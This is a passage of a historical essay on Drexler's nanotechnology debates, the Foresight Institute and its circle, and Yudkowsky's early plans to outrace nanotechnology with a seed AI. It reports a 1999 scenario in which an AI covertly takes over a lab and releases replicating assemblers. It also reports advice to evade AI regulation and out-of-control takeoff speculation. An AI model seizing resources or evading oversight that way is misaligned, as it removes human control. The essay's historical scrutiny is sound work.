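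Drexler answered that an engineer whose reaction gives the wrong product can change the molecules, the angle or the surroundings, or make something different. Smalley doubted that more than a few reactions would work reliably. Their real disagreement was over this number, since Drexler needed only enough reactions to build useful machines and the tools that make them. General principles cannot settle the number, so chemists would have to calculate or test the reactions one at a time, but the two men mostly argued from principle. A milder form of the same complaint appeared on Soft Machines, the blog of physicist Richard Jones. Jones accepts that molecular machines are possible, since cells contain them, but a commenter on the blog's post *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* thought that *Nanosystems* had too little detail even on building with diamond, the material Drexler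 had studied most closely.

Drexler and Smalley also argued about public fear of assemblers. Drexler suspected that Smalley called them impossible because warnings about them might frighten away research money. In his last letter, Smalley described reading thirty school essays about nanotechnology, nearly half of which assumed that self-copying robots were possible. Most of the children were deeply worried, and he accused Drexler and his associates of having "scared our children". The accusation has no bearing on whether assemblers can work, but it shows what Smalley, a Nobel laureate, thought was at stake. If the machines were impossible, the warnings were groundless. Drexler, who thought they were possible, could not be reassured in the same way, and he had already begun distinguishing his factories from the "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots" that the children feared.

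### The review of 2006

In both of his letters, Drexler asked for an independent scientific review. The US National Research Council provided something like one in 2006, when it examined the government's National Nanotechnology Initiative. Its reviewers wrote that people could calculate the performance of molecular manufacturing systems in theory, but could not reliably predict which reactions the systems would eventually carry out, or their error rates, speed or energy efficiency. Nor could anyone say which line of research would lead to such systems. The reviewers did not call molecular manufacturing impossible, and they recommended funding research that could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the theory.

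This was closer to Smalley's practical judgment than to his physics. He and Drexler had failed to settle the range of possible reactions, which the reviewers listed first among the unknowns. Drexler could still say that *Nanosystems* offered cautious minimum figures, not forecasts of what factories would eventually achieve. But those figures depended on the reactions he assumed, and the reviewers wanted to see some of them work.

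### Molecular machines in 2025 and 2026

Protein design, the first step in Drexler's 1981 plan, has advanced beyond anything he could demonstrate at the time. In 2020 AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory measurements. In 2023 the biochemist David Baker's group at the University of Washington published RFdiffusion, an AI program that generates new proteins to fit a required shape or bind to a chosen target. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind, and in 2025 his group reported enzymes designed from scratch that carry out a multi-step reaction. Drexler had expected automated design to speed up the work, and AI has now done so without the use of an assembler.

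These proteins work in water, however, as Smalley said such machines must. Progress with dry machinery has been much slower. Around the time of the debate, researchers used the tip of an atomic force microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back, in a vacuum at about −195°C. This was mechanical chemistry of the kind Smalley said belonged to a pretend world, but it was only one reaction on one material, and it was done with a microscope rather than a molecular-scale arm. Two decades later, Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, set out to repeat the experiment within three months and called the schedule extremely ambitious.

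Rod logic has never been built. In *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints*, Merkle, Freitas and colleagues (2018) replaced the sliding rods with a simpler system of links and joints. They showed that these two parts are enough for a general-purpose computer, but nobody had yet built a working one. Drexler's own Foresight Institute describes the larger goal of self-reproducing systems as still "the frontier" in a history of its first conference, *1989*, written some forty years after *Engines of Creation*.

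Drexler's 1981 claims have held up better so far than his 1992 claims. Engineers can design molecular parts, as he said, but after more than thirty years the list of dry, mechanically guided reactions is still short, as Smalley expected. That short list is weaker evidence for Smalley's claim that assemblers are impossible, because few people have tried to build one. From 2001, the National Nanotechnology Initiative spent billions of dollars, mostly on new materials and smaller devices that would have been worth making whether Drexler or Smalley was right. Drexler later wrote that the initiative seemed from a distance to be pursuing his vision, but looked different up close.

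## The Foresight Institute and its circle, 1986 to 1999

Drexler promoted his ideas without waiting for chemists to accept them. By the time he took his doctorate in 1991, his supporters had a study group at MIT and an institute in California, with their own newsletter and conferences. Minsky advised both organisations, so their records help to show whether he worked for the cause or only lent it his name. The records also help to show where Drexler's readers met people who were thinking about superhuman machines.

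### From the study group to the institute

Drexler founded the MIT Nanotechnology Study Group to discuss how people might cope with the opportunities and dangers of the new field, according to *Kim Eric Drexler*. In *Critique of Nanotechnology*, Garfinkel recalled coming across the group as an MIT student when it was just forming. Its members, who were computer scientists rather than chemists or physicists, handed out drawings of gears, bearings and memory circuits a few nanometres across. They did not much care whether a particular drawing would work, because they assumed that if it failed another would succeed. They wanted to know what tiny robots would mean for medicine, industry and war, and what would happen if an army of them got out of control.

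Garfinkel meant this as a criticism and called the members forerunners of a "cult". He thought self-copying machines appealed to programmers because they resembled two familiar computing ideas: recursion, in which a function refers to itself, and massive parallelism, in which thousands of simple processors share one problem. Drexler replied that computer scientists are really engineers, who value small, fast, controllable things and are used to technological revolutions. Both explanations are plausible. People who think about AI risk also assume that a future machine will exist and ask what happens if it escapes control, but they could have picked up that habit from science fiction as easily as from a study group.

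Drexler and Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986, to coincide with the publication of *Engines of Creation*. By October 1988, according to the institute's *Foresight Update No 4* (1988), Drexler was its president, Peterson its secretary-treasurer and newsletter editor, and James Bennett its third director. Its four advisers were Stewart Brand, creator of the *Whole Earth Catalog*; the physicist Gerald Feinberg; Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College; and Minsky, the only AI researcher among them.

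The institute's stated goal was to prepare for future technologies in general. In the same newsletter, Peterson asked for volunteers to freeze tissue from endangered species so that later generations could use nanotechnology to restore them. In the 1980s, the institute's main response to danger was to try to improve public debate. Members were working on hypertext publishing, a system of linked documents that would show readers the criticisms of an argument and any replies. Drexler had recommended this in *Engines of Creation* because he thought people would handle dangerous technologies better if they could tell good arguments from bad ones.

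Peterson later called the study group the institute's predecessor, but the group continued at MIT after Drexler and Peterson had set up in California. In January 1990 it held a two-day symposium with eleven speakers, according to the MIT Nanotechnology Study Group's *MIT NSG IAP program* (1990). Drexler gave the opening lectures, and most of the other talks covered laboratory work on subjects such as bacterial motors and carbon tubes. The sociologist Gary Marx spoke on privacy, which the organisers summed up as the question of whether people would "dare NOT watch" one another. None of the talks was about AI, and Minsky did not speak.

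### The conferences

According to a history by the Foresight Institute, the institute and its supporters held symposia at MIT in January 1987 and in Seattle in February 1989. Their first research conference opened on 27 October 1989, ten days after the Loma Prieta earthquake, and the organisers had to move it from Stanford to a hotel in Palo Alto. The institute counts 150 invited participants from three continents. Researchers from companies such as DuPont and IBM described protein design and the imaging of single atoms. Merkle discussed how to control self-replicating systems. Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems, who would warn the public about such systems eleven years later, asked what people could do with a trillion processors and admitted he had trouble imagining it. Minsky had suggested in his foreword that people could use them to build an intelligent machine.

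The organisers also invited people to speak about the technology's consequences. The economist Gordon Tullock assessed the economic effects, Kantrowitz argued for open research instead of secrecy, and Lester Milbrath asked whether society would be wise enough to use the technology well. Scientists interested only in the laboratory results could skip these talks, but anyone who attended the whole programme heard about the dangers as part of the subject.

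The second research conference, in November 1991, was also by invitation. According to the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Conference* (1991), the institute sponsored it jointly with Stanford's materials science department and a research centre at the University of Tokyo. Drexler therefore had academic partners by the time he received his doctorate.

The third meeting, the First General Conference on Nanotechnology, took place in Palo Alto on 11–14 November 1992 and was for a wider public. More than 200 entrepreneurs, policymakers, students and investors came, and Apple Computer was the main sponsor, according to the Foresight Institute. The speakers covered the technical background first, then applications and funding, and finally what the change to nanotechnology would mean and when it might come.

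### Minsky's talk

"Virtual Molecular Reality", Minsky's talk in the proceedings of the 1992 conference, describes his early plans for tiny machine shops. At Minsky's request, Drexler introduced him as the inventor of the confocal scanning microscope instead of as a founder of AI, but Minsky soon began discussing AI.

Minsky compared critics of machine minds and of nanotechnology to people who, a century earlier, had insisted that no arrangement of chemicals could be alive, because nobody could reduce the "vital spirit" to anything so understandable. He said the critics of AI had replaced "vital spirit" with "consciousness".

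He suggested asking such critics how they chose the words they had just spoken, or how their brains decided which shoe to put on first that morning. They would not know. If consciousness means awareness of the processes behind one's own thinking, he argued, people have hardly any. A program written in LISP, then the language of most AI research, could do better, because with its "trace" function switched on it could in principle report how it had reached each decision, until it ran out of memory.

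This is a good reply to anyone who defines consciousness as self-knowledge, but it does not answer critics who mean the experience of seeing red or feeling pain, which a list of decisions does not explain. That gap hardly matters to the question of danger, because a machine could outwit people without feeling anything. The remark about tracing matters more, because a machine that can report how it reached a decision is easier to supervise. Minsky was thinking of programs made of explicit rules. The neural networks that now dominate AI store what they have learned as billions of numbers, and a complete record of their calculations is not a readable list of reasons.

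Minsky also answered the complaint that AI had slowed down since the 1960s. He said that researchers had solved the easy problems first, but that the slowdown was partly an illusion. Recent progress looks slow in any field because nobody can tell yet which new results will turn out to be important. This also makes it hard to notice when progress is speeding up.

Afterwards, someone in the audience asked whether people were going to become a new form of life. Minsky said yes, and that he was appalled at how readily people put up with the bodies and brains they had. The brain has trillions of connections, he said, yet most people can remember a seven-digit phone number but need pencil and paper for ten digits. He expected surgery with molecular machines to cure most diseases and ageing, and then to improve the brain. He said that humanity was approaching what Vinge called a "period of singularity".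 People would soon have to decide what kind of homes to build for their transplanted minds, and those who could not wait could have themselves frozen. He stopped there because he was afraid of frightening away possible sponsors.

Minsky therefore expected people to become the superior minds themselves in the singularity, so the question of how to control those minds did not arise. Drexler had warned in *Engines of Creation* that AI systems might displace humanity, but six years later Minsky described the same future to Drexler's own supporters as an escape from a bad bargain.

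The last question was about hackers. Minsky distinguished them from "crackers", who break into systems, and said that there were "glorious prospects" and "dreadful prospects". He said society would have to stay open enough to catch malicious people before they did anything too bad, and people might have to give up their privacy. He ended with a joke about quasars, which he described as exploded galaxies, wondering how many had been "science-fair projects that got out of hand". This was the closest he came in the talk to discussing a very large accident. His remedy was meant for deliberate crimes. Watching everyone might reveal a plot, but it might not give any warning that a machine was about to escape from people who meant no harm.

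Openness also conflicts with Drexler's fear of states that watch all their citizens, because a government strong enough to catch every malicious inventor could watch everyone. One possible solution is to let citizens watch the government too. The science fiction writer David Brin argued for this in *The Transparent Society* and spoke about the book at a Foresight meeting in 1998.

### What Minsky did as an adviser

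At one of the conference's brainstorming sessions, members proposed a prize for research leading to molecular nanotechnology, and two of them, Marc Arnold and Ted Kaehler, pledged the first money. Minsky was one of the eleven judges who chose the winner a year later, according to the Foresight Institute (1993). The other judges included Drexler, Merkle and Kary Mullis, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry that week. They gave the $5,000 prize to Charles Musgrave, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, for modelling a tool that could pull a single hydrogen atom off a surface. Removing the hydrogen leaves a reactive spot where another tool can add something, so it is one of the basic steps in building diamond mechanically.

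Minsky also spoke at a meeting for the institute's long-term supporters in May 1997. Peterson (1997), in *Archive of Announcements for May 2-4, 1997, Senior Associate Gathering*, called his attendance the biggest surprise of the weekend. She could not tell members his topic, only that it would probably touch on nanotechnology. His one-hour slot, including discussion, was the longest for any single speaker. In July 2000 the Foresight Institute (2000) still used his name to advertise its meetings, in a list of past speakers and participants that also included Vinge, Kurzweil and Joy.

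Minsky did a modest amount of work for the institute. He spoke at meetings, judged a prize and, by Peterson's account, gave advice from the beginning. The institute also benefited from his reputation. In 1990 it reported that he had won the Japan Prize, worth $318,000, and reminded readers that he was on its board of advisers. None of his known tasks involved drafting safety rules for replicators or AI.

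### Programs that trade with one another

AI reached the institute's readers mostly through articles and papers about computing. In the October 1988 newsletter, Merkle asked how much information a human memory holds. One method was to count synapses, perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ of them, and allow a few bits for each. Merkle preferred the work of Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, who had studied how much people retain. In the experiments Landauer used, people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, then took tests, some of them multiple choice, that could detect even vague memories. He concluded that people store about two bits a second, or roughly a billion bits in a lifetime.

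A billion bits is 125 megabytes, which would have fitted on a large hard disk of the time. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler had given each of 10¹⁵ synapses its own tiny computer. If Landauer was right, a machine might hold everything a person knows without hardware on that scale, and so without assemblers. But storing knowledge is much easier than using it, and Landauer's figure does not measure how much calculation thinking requires.

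Peterson announced that the next issue would cover directions in AI. The newsletters also reached people who didn't subscribe, because Josh Hall, a computer scientist at Rutgers University, reprinted them in sci.nanotech, the internet discussion group he moderated.

In 1988, Mark Miller and Drexler published three papers on computing as a market. They developed the Agora proposal from *Engines of Creation* and called market-based systems "agoric". Miller gave a talk on the subject at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto that June. He later donated forty sets of the papers, which the Foresight Institute offered to members for $2.05 in postage.

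The papers start from the observation that programs, like people, have goals and limited resources. In an ordinary computer, a central scheduler decides which program runs next and how much memory it gets. Miller and Drexler wanted programs to buy processor time and storage from one another, at prices that would show where resources were scarce. They thought markets were a better model for computing than biological ecosystems, because a buyer and a seller both expect to gain from a sale, while a predator gains by destroying its prey.

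They proposed auctioning processor time and letting a program's bid rise as it waited. If urgent jobs keep arriving with bids of 10, a patient job that starts at 1 and raises its bid by 1 every second will bid 11 after ten seconds and run next. Urgent jobs can therefore delay it but can't shut it out forever. For storage, a program would pay rent on its data and pass the cost on to whoever used them. Computers could then delete data that nobody would pay to keep, even when the data were spread over several machines whose owners did not trust one another.

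A market might also have prevented the cheating in EURISKO, where one rule rose to the top by taking credit for other rules' discoveries. In an agoric system, a rule would earn nothing unless customers paid for its results. The economist Don Lavoie led a small group, the Agorics Project, that hoped instead to use the method to model how money had evolved from barter. Its members were mostly economists and needed someone who could program.

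A market works only if its members have to pay for what they want, so an agoric system relies on the computer's security to stop programs from seizing one another's data and processor time. A program that could break that security, or persuade a person to switch it off, would not have to trade. If programs became much more capable than the people who designed the security, the market would no longer protect anyone from them.

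### Vinge's reply to Drexler

Vernor Vinge, a fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science, doubted in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people could safely confine superhuman machines. He credited Drexler with the view that such machines would threaten humanity's position.

Vinge's 1993 essay is a documented link between Drexler and the early discussion of the singularity. It also shows that Vinge, one of the main writers on the subject, by then associated Drexler with a position on AI as well as with nanotechnology. But Vinge did not get the idea of the singularity from Drexler. He had used the word in print in 1983, three years before *Engines of Creation*. Minsky also knew Vinge's work independently of Drexler, and had written an afterword to a 1984 edition of Vinge's story *True Names*. The printed version of Minsky's 1992 conference talk uses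 Vinge's phrase. He gave the talk about four months before the essay, but he could have added the phrase when he prepared the talk for print.

Vinge was part of Drexler's circle despite his doubts. In September 2000 he was a special guest of the Foresight Institute, which offered ten places in an informal seminar with him. Members had taken all ten by 11 August.

### Senior Associates and Extropians

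Vinge's seminar was for Senior Associates, members who had pledged to support the institute for five years. In 1997 the minimum pledge was $250 a year. In return they could attend private weekend gatherings, where they heard talks, swapped contacts and sometimes looked for jobs or investors, and Peterson told people to bring a CV and a swimsuit. By May 1999 the organisers were advertising for "200 of the most forward-looking minds on the planet", in the words of the Foresight Institute's *1999 Foresight Gathering "Group Genius" Weekend* (1999).

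The gatherings were off the record. The programmes show who was due to speak, but not what people said or whether an argument about AI changed anyone's mind.

Nanotechnology took up most of the time. At the 1995 gathering, Arnold and another entrepreneur, Jim Von Ehr, founded the Feynman Grand Prize, which offered $250,000 to the first team to build a working nanoscale robot arm and computing device. A year later, members wrote on their badges when they expected someone to win it. Drexler had expected software to speed up work on assemblers, but according to the Foresight Institute's *1996 Senior Associate Gathering* (1996), his supporters at the gathering discussed whether control software would be the main obstacle to nanotechnology, as it was for ordinary robots.

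In September 1999 the members could hear Lenat speak. The organisers wrote in the Foresight Institute's *Program 1999 Fall Foresight Weekend* (1999) that they had been "keeping an eye on" him since EURISKO appeared in *Engines of Creation*. By then he had spent fifteen years on CYC, an attempt to give a computer the millions of everyday facts that most people know. The organisers recommended CYC as one of the few things on which Minsky, McCarthy and Edward Feigenbaum, another AI pioneer, could agree.

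At the same weekend, Neil Jacobstein of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a sister organisation, asked members to comment on draft safety guidelines for nanotechnology. The organisers wanted to make development safer without slowing it down, and they expected that if they did not write the rules, other people might write ones they would dislike. There was no session on guidelines for AI, although Drexler had named replicators and AI as parallel dangers thirteen years earlier.

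Some people at the gatherings also belonged to the Extropians, whose email list became a main meeting place for people interested in the singularity. The clearest case is the lawyer Greg Burch, who spoke about legal issues in 1998. The Foresight Institute's *Announcements for May 29-31, 1998, Senior Associate Gathering* (1998) describes him as "extropian". The institute also published a photograph of the event that shows Natasha Vita-More, an artist and prominent Extropian.

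Other connections are easier to exaggerate. Merkle and Miller regularly spoke at Foresight, but that alone does not make them Extropians. The economist Robin Hanson invented "idea futures", a market in which people bet on scientific claims. If a contract pays a dollar when a claim comes true and sells for 30 cents, the traders put the chance at about 30 percent. According to the Foresight Institute, members ran such a market at a 1999 gathering and added claims in 2000 about how and when AI would arrive. Hanson may not have been present, although the market used his idea.

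Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, was very active on its email list in the late 1990s, as were his wife, Vita-More, and Yudkowsky, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026). The Extropy Institute's *Support our future* lists More, Minsky and Peterson among the keynote speakers at an online meeting in 2004. That meeting took place too late to show that More attended Foresight's gatherings in the 1990s.

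The two groups exchanged news even when people did not move between them. Aegis (1998), in *June 30 deadline for Nanotech Conf abstracts*, sent the Extropians a call for papers for Foresight's next research conference and asked them to forward it. In May 2000 the institute opened its weblog, Nanodot, with a notice of Yudkowsky's paper on self-improving AI. The Extropians' list also reached people who could not attend the gatherings. Grigg (2000), in *a coming gathering of Senior Associates at the Foresight Institute*, complained there that he missed "all the cool stuff by being poor and living in Alaska", and asked attendees to send a report.

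## The early singularitarians and the race against nanotechnology, 1996 to 2000

Grigg asked people going to Foresight's May 2000 gathering to send back a report, and he named one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky was twenty and signed his emails as a Senior Associate of the Foresight Institute and a member of the Extropy Institute. That January he had published a plan for building a superhuman AI by 2010, and he was in a hurry because he expected nanotechnology to destroy the world.

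### How Yudkowsky met Drexler's ideas

Yudkowsky wrote the first version of his essay *Staring into the Singularity* in November 1996, when he was seventeen, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The essay is poor evidence of what he thought at that age, because a reader in the LessWrong thread *timeline of major eliezer yudkowsky publications* could find no copy older than one Yudkowsky had updated in 2000.

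The record is firmer from September 1998, when Yudkowsky told the Extropians about a long, half-finished document in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)* (Yudkowsky, 1998). The document was about how to build a *seed AI*, a program that starts below human level and improves its own design. One of its joking subtitles was "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps". He took "Power", meaning a superhuman mind, from Vinge's fiction. In March 1999 he opened an email list for singularitarians.

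He had known about nanotechnology for much longer. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, wrote that he had lived with the prospect of it "since age eleven", an age he reached in September 1990. He did not say where he had come across it. The dates rule out Vinge's 1993 essay on the singularity and Regis's *Nano!* (1995), and the Extropians' list was only getting started in 1991. *Engines of Creation* had been in print for four years by 1990, and Regis's earlier book, *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* (1990), had Drexler among its subjects. He could have found the idea in either book or in a magazine article. In any case the idea was Drexler's, since hardly anyone else was promoting assemblers in 1990.

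Yudkowsky admired Drexler. In the plan he recalled McCarthy's joke that AI needed 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects. He wrote that he aspired to be "the Drexler of transhuman AI" and hoped that one Drexler and another 0.3 Manhattan Projects would be enough.

### The forecasts of 1999

Yudkowsky admired Drexler but did not trust his safeguards. On 5 January 1999 he told the Extropians mailing list that the first uses of nanotechnology would be entirely destructive. He expected researchers at Foresight, or at Zyvex, a company trying to build assemblers, to "naively release the information", after which somebody would turn the Earth into gray goo. Billy Brown, another list member, objected that Foresight's people took gray goo seriously and had thought a good deal about how to avoid it. Yudkowsky replied that active shields were "a pipe dream". He said they might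 cope with malfunctioning assemblers, but military replicators would always beat them.

His reasons concerned how states would behave. A country could develop nanoweapons with less visible preparation than nuclear weapons, would have more to gain by using them, and would find them better suited to a first strike. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate, so a weapon that can disarm the enemy in one attack gives both sides a reason to strike first. A nuclear power that saw itself falling behind might attack while it still could. Drexler had described much of this in 1986, but he thought a careful leading force could use its head start to build a shield.

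Yudkowsky said the only half-sane analysis he had seen was *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which Mark Gubrud had presented at Foresight's own research conference in 1997. The charge of naivety was therefore partly unfair, because Foresight's leaders had at least given a hearing to the case that Yudkowsky found convincing.

In March he put numbers on his fears. Humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it", Yudkowsky wrote, in a message that a member known as den Otter quoted in reply on 25 March 1999. He gave these dates:

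| Event | Most realistic date | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnological war | before 2015 | 2003 |
| Seed AI | 2020 | 2006 |

The war comes first on either set of dates. His 30 percent figure took into account every way humanity might fail, including a bad AI, so it does not mean that he gave nanotechnology a 70 percent chance of killing everyone.

Yudkowsky took the risk of a bad AI seriously. In the same discussion he called the way Powers would treat people "a fifty-fifty coinflip". He still wanted to build one quickly, because he thought a good result from it was ten times more likely than all other happy outcomes combined. Years later he recalled having once believed in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences, which is hard to reconcile with even odds. He may have held the two views at different times, or have been more certain in some arguments than in others.

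If the AI has an even chance of being safe, rushing to build it makes sense only if people's chance of surviving without it is below one half. Yudkowsky thought it was far below. Brown thought humanity had a very good chance of surviving the arrival of nanotechnology even if nobody built an early seed AI. Combined with Yudkowsky's even odds of a safe AI, Brown's estimate favors waiting. Brown did not draw that conclusion, and said he had arrived at the same place as Yudkowsky from a completely different direction. But the case for speed depended heavily on the forecast about nanotechnology, which nobody on the list could test.

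Den Otter wanted to escape instead. He proposed a spacecraft that could keep its passengers safe for ten years or more, or a small settlement on Mars. In the thread about Yudkowsky's AI, Brown objected that an industrial civilisation needs hundreds of thousands of specialists, and several million people to advance its technology. Den Otter answered that the aim was survival, and that it was wise to be some distance from Earth once people started playing with nanoweapons. Yudkowsky objected to the idea that some people could save themselves separately. "We're all in this together", he wrote, arguing that a Power that preserved anybody would have no reason to let the rest die.

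The two men resumed the argument that August. Den Otter preferred *uploading*, copying a person's mind into a computer, to building an AI from scratch, since he saw no reason to trust an AI more than himself. He also thought Yudkowsky had contradicted himself by expecting almost everything Drexler had described within a year of the first assembler but putting uploading in 2040. In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, Yudkowsky (1999) explained that the 2040 date assumed no nanotechnology. Once assemblers existed, he expected military replicators in three months, spaceships in six, shields against accidental gray goo in a year, a lunar colony in two years and uploading in four, so the weapons would arrive before either the colony or uploading.

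Den Otter's best objection was that an AI would be a far more formidable weapon than goo. People might trick or avoid goo because it is stupid, whereas an AI could keep inventing new ways through their defences. Yudkowsky saw little difference between vaporising the Earth and "just toasting it to charcoal", since everyone would be dead either way. He cared more that an AI "can have a conscience".

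He admitted that he might not be worrying enough about people who would misuse AI, and might be accusing Zyvex of naivety while being "just as stupid myself". He hoped the speed of the change would prevent misuse, guessing that a self-improving AI would go from below human intelligence to far above it in "a sharp snap". The early versions would be too weak to be a threat, the final ones would be too clever for anyone to control, and the versions in between would not last long enough to matter.

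If Yudkowsky's guess about speed is right, this answers the worry about misuse but makes the other danger worse. Nobody could correct the AI's goals as it became more intelligent, so the outcome would depend entirely on the conscience it started with. Drexler had wanted several AI systems to check one another and people to build institutions to manage them while they were still weak, but such a fast change would leave no time for either.

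Den Otter also asked why, if nanotechnology was going to blow up the world, Yudkowsky did nothing to stop it. Yudkowsky answered that he could influence only the people who were probably the best of the possible developers. He said it would be foolish to assassinate "my own role model", the one person with the wariness and influence to keep things from getting worse. He did not name the role model, but he almost certainly meant Drexler.

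In October, Yudkowsky (1999) described how he would like events to go instead. In the timeline in *The next 100 months*, nothing much happens until 8 January 2008, when a future Singularity Institute runs its seed AI on the world's spare computers. By 10 a.m. the AI has taken over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the institute's basement and is making an assembler. By 11 the assembler is quietly reproducing throughout the atmosphere. The singularity follows at 2 p.m., with "No time to panic". In its press release, the institute has mentioned only that it is testing an AI.

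Yudkowsky wrote this partly for fun, but it reverses Drexler's order of events. The AI comes first and makes the assembler in an hour. The happy ending is physically close to the disaster Freitas analysed a few months later, in which replicators spread through the air before anyone notices. It is happy only because of the character of the AI controlling the replicators.

### The Plan to Singularity

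Yudkowsky gave the singularitarians an early version of his plan in September 1999. On 1 January 2000, he announced the first public version, about 400 kilobytes long, in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000). He wanted to tell people what to do rather than make a forecast.

Yudkowsky defined winning as bringing about at least one mind greater than human, with enough power to prevent catastrophe and decide on the next step, and losing as the destruction of all intelligent life in the Solar System. He considered AI the best way to win and nanotechnology the most likely cause of losing. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology", he wrote. He set a target date of 2010 and said 2005 would be better.

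He thought one team could not write a whole mind on any realistic budget, so he wanted an industry to do most of the development. Volunteers would create a new programming language, Flare, and a basic AI design, Aicore, and give both away. Businesses would adopt the AI as a tool for writing and debugging software. He argued that people have a part of the brain devoted to vision but no equivalent for code, so a human programmer is like a blind painter, and an AI with a sense for code would be worth a lot of money. Companies would then improve the AI for profit, and everyone could share the improvements. Eventually a project called Elisson would turn the result into a seed AI, which would run on rented supercomputers.

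EURISKO gave him confidence that this was possible. He called it the best existing example of a seed AI, "or, for that matter, of any AI". He also thought it was the only real attempt at a complete mind, which comforted him because it meant that AI had no long history of failure at the task. He thought researchers had mostly been looking for one simple principle of intelligence. He concluded from Lenat's papers that success would depend more on being willing to write every feature a mind needs, however tedious the work.

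EURISKO is a less encouraging example than Yudkowsky made it out to be, because a seed AI has to rewrite the code that controls it, and EURISKO had failed at that. Yudkowsky had read the EURISKO papers himself rather than relying on Drexler's account, though *Engines of Creation* may have led him to them.

The plan also called for a nonprofit "Singularity Institute". He thought that about $100,000 would be enough to start it and that $300,000 would keep it going for three years. He looked at Foresight for the details. He noted that its board had only three members, and wrote that a detailed history of the organisation would have made his own document much easier to write. He wanted his institute to publish its accounts and even its salaries.

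Yudkowsky was less open towards the public and the government. He advised supporters to oppose any attempt to regulate AI development, and to evade the rules if that failed. He thought that maybe they should reach the singularity without its becoming a public policy issue, if they could. Drexler, by contrast, had proposed keeping the leading force under public scrutiny. Yudkowsky's impatience follows from his deadline, since a public debate could easily use up the years he thought were left.

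### Choosing between futures

In an appendix Yudkowsky explained how he had chosen the plan. He called the method "navigation". A navigator lists the possible futures, estimates how likely each would be after a given action, and judges how good each one is. The value of action *A* is then

*V*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*F* | *A*) × *G*(*F*)

where *P*(*F* | *A*) is the probability of future *F* if someone takes the action, *G*(*F*) is the value of that future, and the sum covers every future on the list. The navigator takes the action with the highest total.

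Yudkowsky gave an example with two actions. The first has a 30 percent chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50 percent chance of leading to a singularity. The second lowers these chances to 20 and 45 percent. He did not say which is better, and the answer depends on how bad the war would be compared with how good the singularity would be. If a singularity is worth 1, the war is worth −*x* and anything else is worth 0, the first action scores 0.5 − 0.3*x* and the second 0.45 − 0.2*x*. The second is therefore better whenever *x* is more than 0.5, meaning that the war is more than half as bad as the singularity is good. His first rule of navigation, "Don't toast the planet; don't lose permanently", also favors accepting a smaller chance of a singularity to reduce the risk of war.

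Yudkowsky estimated deadlines by asking when each technology would arrive at the current rate of progress if none of the others came first. For nanotechnology, he started with Drexler's prediction of 2015, which *Wired* had quoted in 1995. After adjusting for recent news, he put the even-odds date at 2012, with a 95 percent chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020, and then said 2010 or earlier now looked right. He put AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040. AI was ten years behind nanotechnology, but he thought it would be easy to speed up because it needed mainly programmers and computers. Uploading was thirty years behind and needed laboratories. He concluded that only AI could win the race, and that supporters of uploading should not sabotage AI, because a quarrel would delay both and make war more likely.

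The plan's clearest documented debt to Drexler is the deadline that drove everything else in it. The deadline began as one of Drexler's forecasts, and Yudkowsky moved it earlier.

It was also the weakest number. Yudkowsky said he never did the arithmetic, because estimates that were right to within a factor of ten were usually enough to show what to do. If small changes in the assumptions would change the answer, he added, navigation was the wrong tool. By that standard he should have hesitated. If nanotechnology arrived ten or fifteen years later than expected, the reason to hurry disappeared, and experts could easily be wrong by that much about a machine nobody had begun to build. He also admitted that he found it hard to picture how the war would start, or what nanotechnology would be able to do at each stage. By the end of 2026 nobody had built an assembler.

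### If nanotechnology came first

Yudkowsky thought he might lose the race and planned for that too. The first priority would be to keep some people alive, most likely in self-sustaining space stations that could grow. The stations would have to be in place, away from the fighting, before anyone had military nanotechnology. He therefore wanted engineers to design them in advance, and he used Drexler's term for this, *design-ahead*.

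Yudkowsky considered another kind of design-ahead more effective. Programmers could write a crude seed AI that was too slow for any existing computer and have it ready for the first nanocomputers, the tiny, fast machines that assemblers would make possible. The AI would make up for its stupidity by searching through far more possibilities. He cited Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Yudkowsky believed it examined two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two, which made it about a billionth as smart. IBM's figure was nearer 200 million positions a second, but Deep Blue still shows that fast search can make up for a lack of intelligence in chess. The argument may not apply elsewhere, because the rules of chess specify exactly which moves are legal and who has won, while a program trying to redesign itself has no such rules for judging its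 changes.

The remaining ideas were more desperate. Surgeons might attach tiny devices to a volunteer's neurons to make them clever enough to write the AI, though he noted that machines able to work inside a living brain would probably come later than weapons. People might learn to recognise their own rationalising on a brain scanner, which would make them harder to corrupt with power. After a nuclear war, survivors in Australia might use a store of knowledge about AI. He also recommended getting to know the people at Zyvex and suggested that an endorsement from Drexler might help.

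### War delayed and computers hurried

On 15 March 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote to someone on the Extropians' list who hoped to prevent a nanotechnological war. He wished them luck, called the task "hopeless" in the long run, and gave them three goals: to delay the war until at least a couple of years after the invention of nanocomputers, to speed up nanocomputers as much as possible, and to get the machines to Lenat, Moravec, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and himself. If governments restricted the technology, he wanted four or five licences.

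He said how much computing he needed:

- At least 10¹⁷ operations a second, with 10¹⁴ bytes of memory. The fastest supercomputer of the day managed about 2.4 × 10¹², so this was roughly forty thousand times more.
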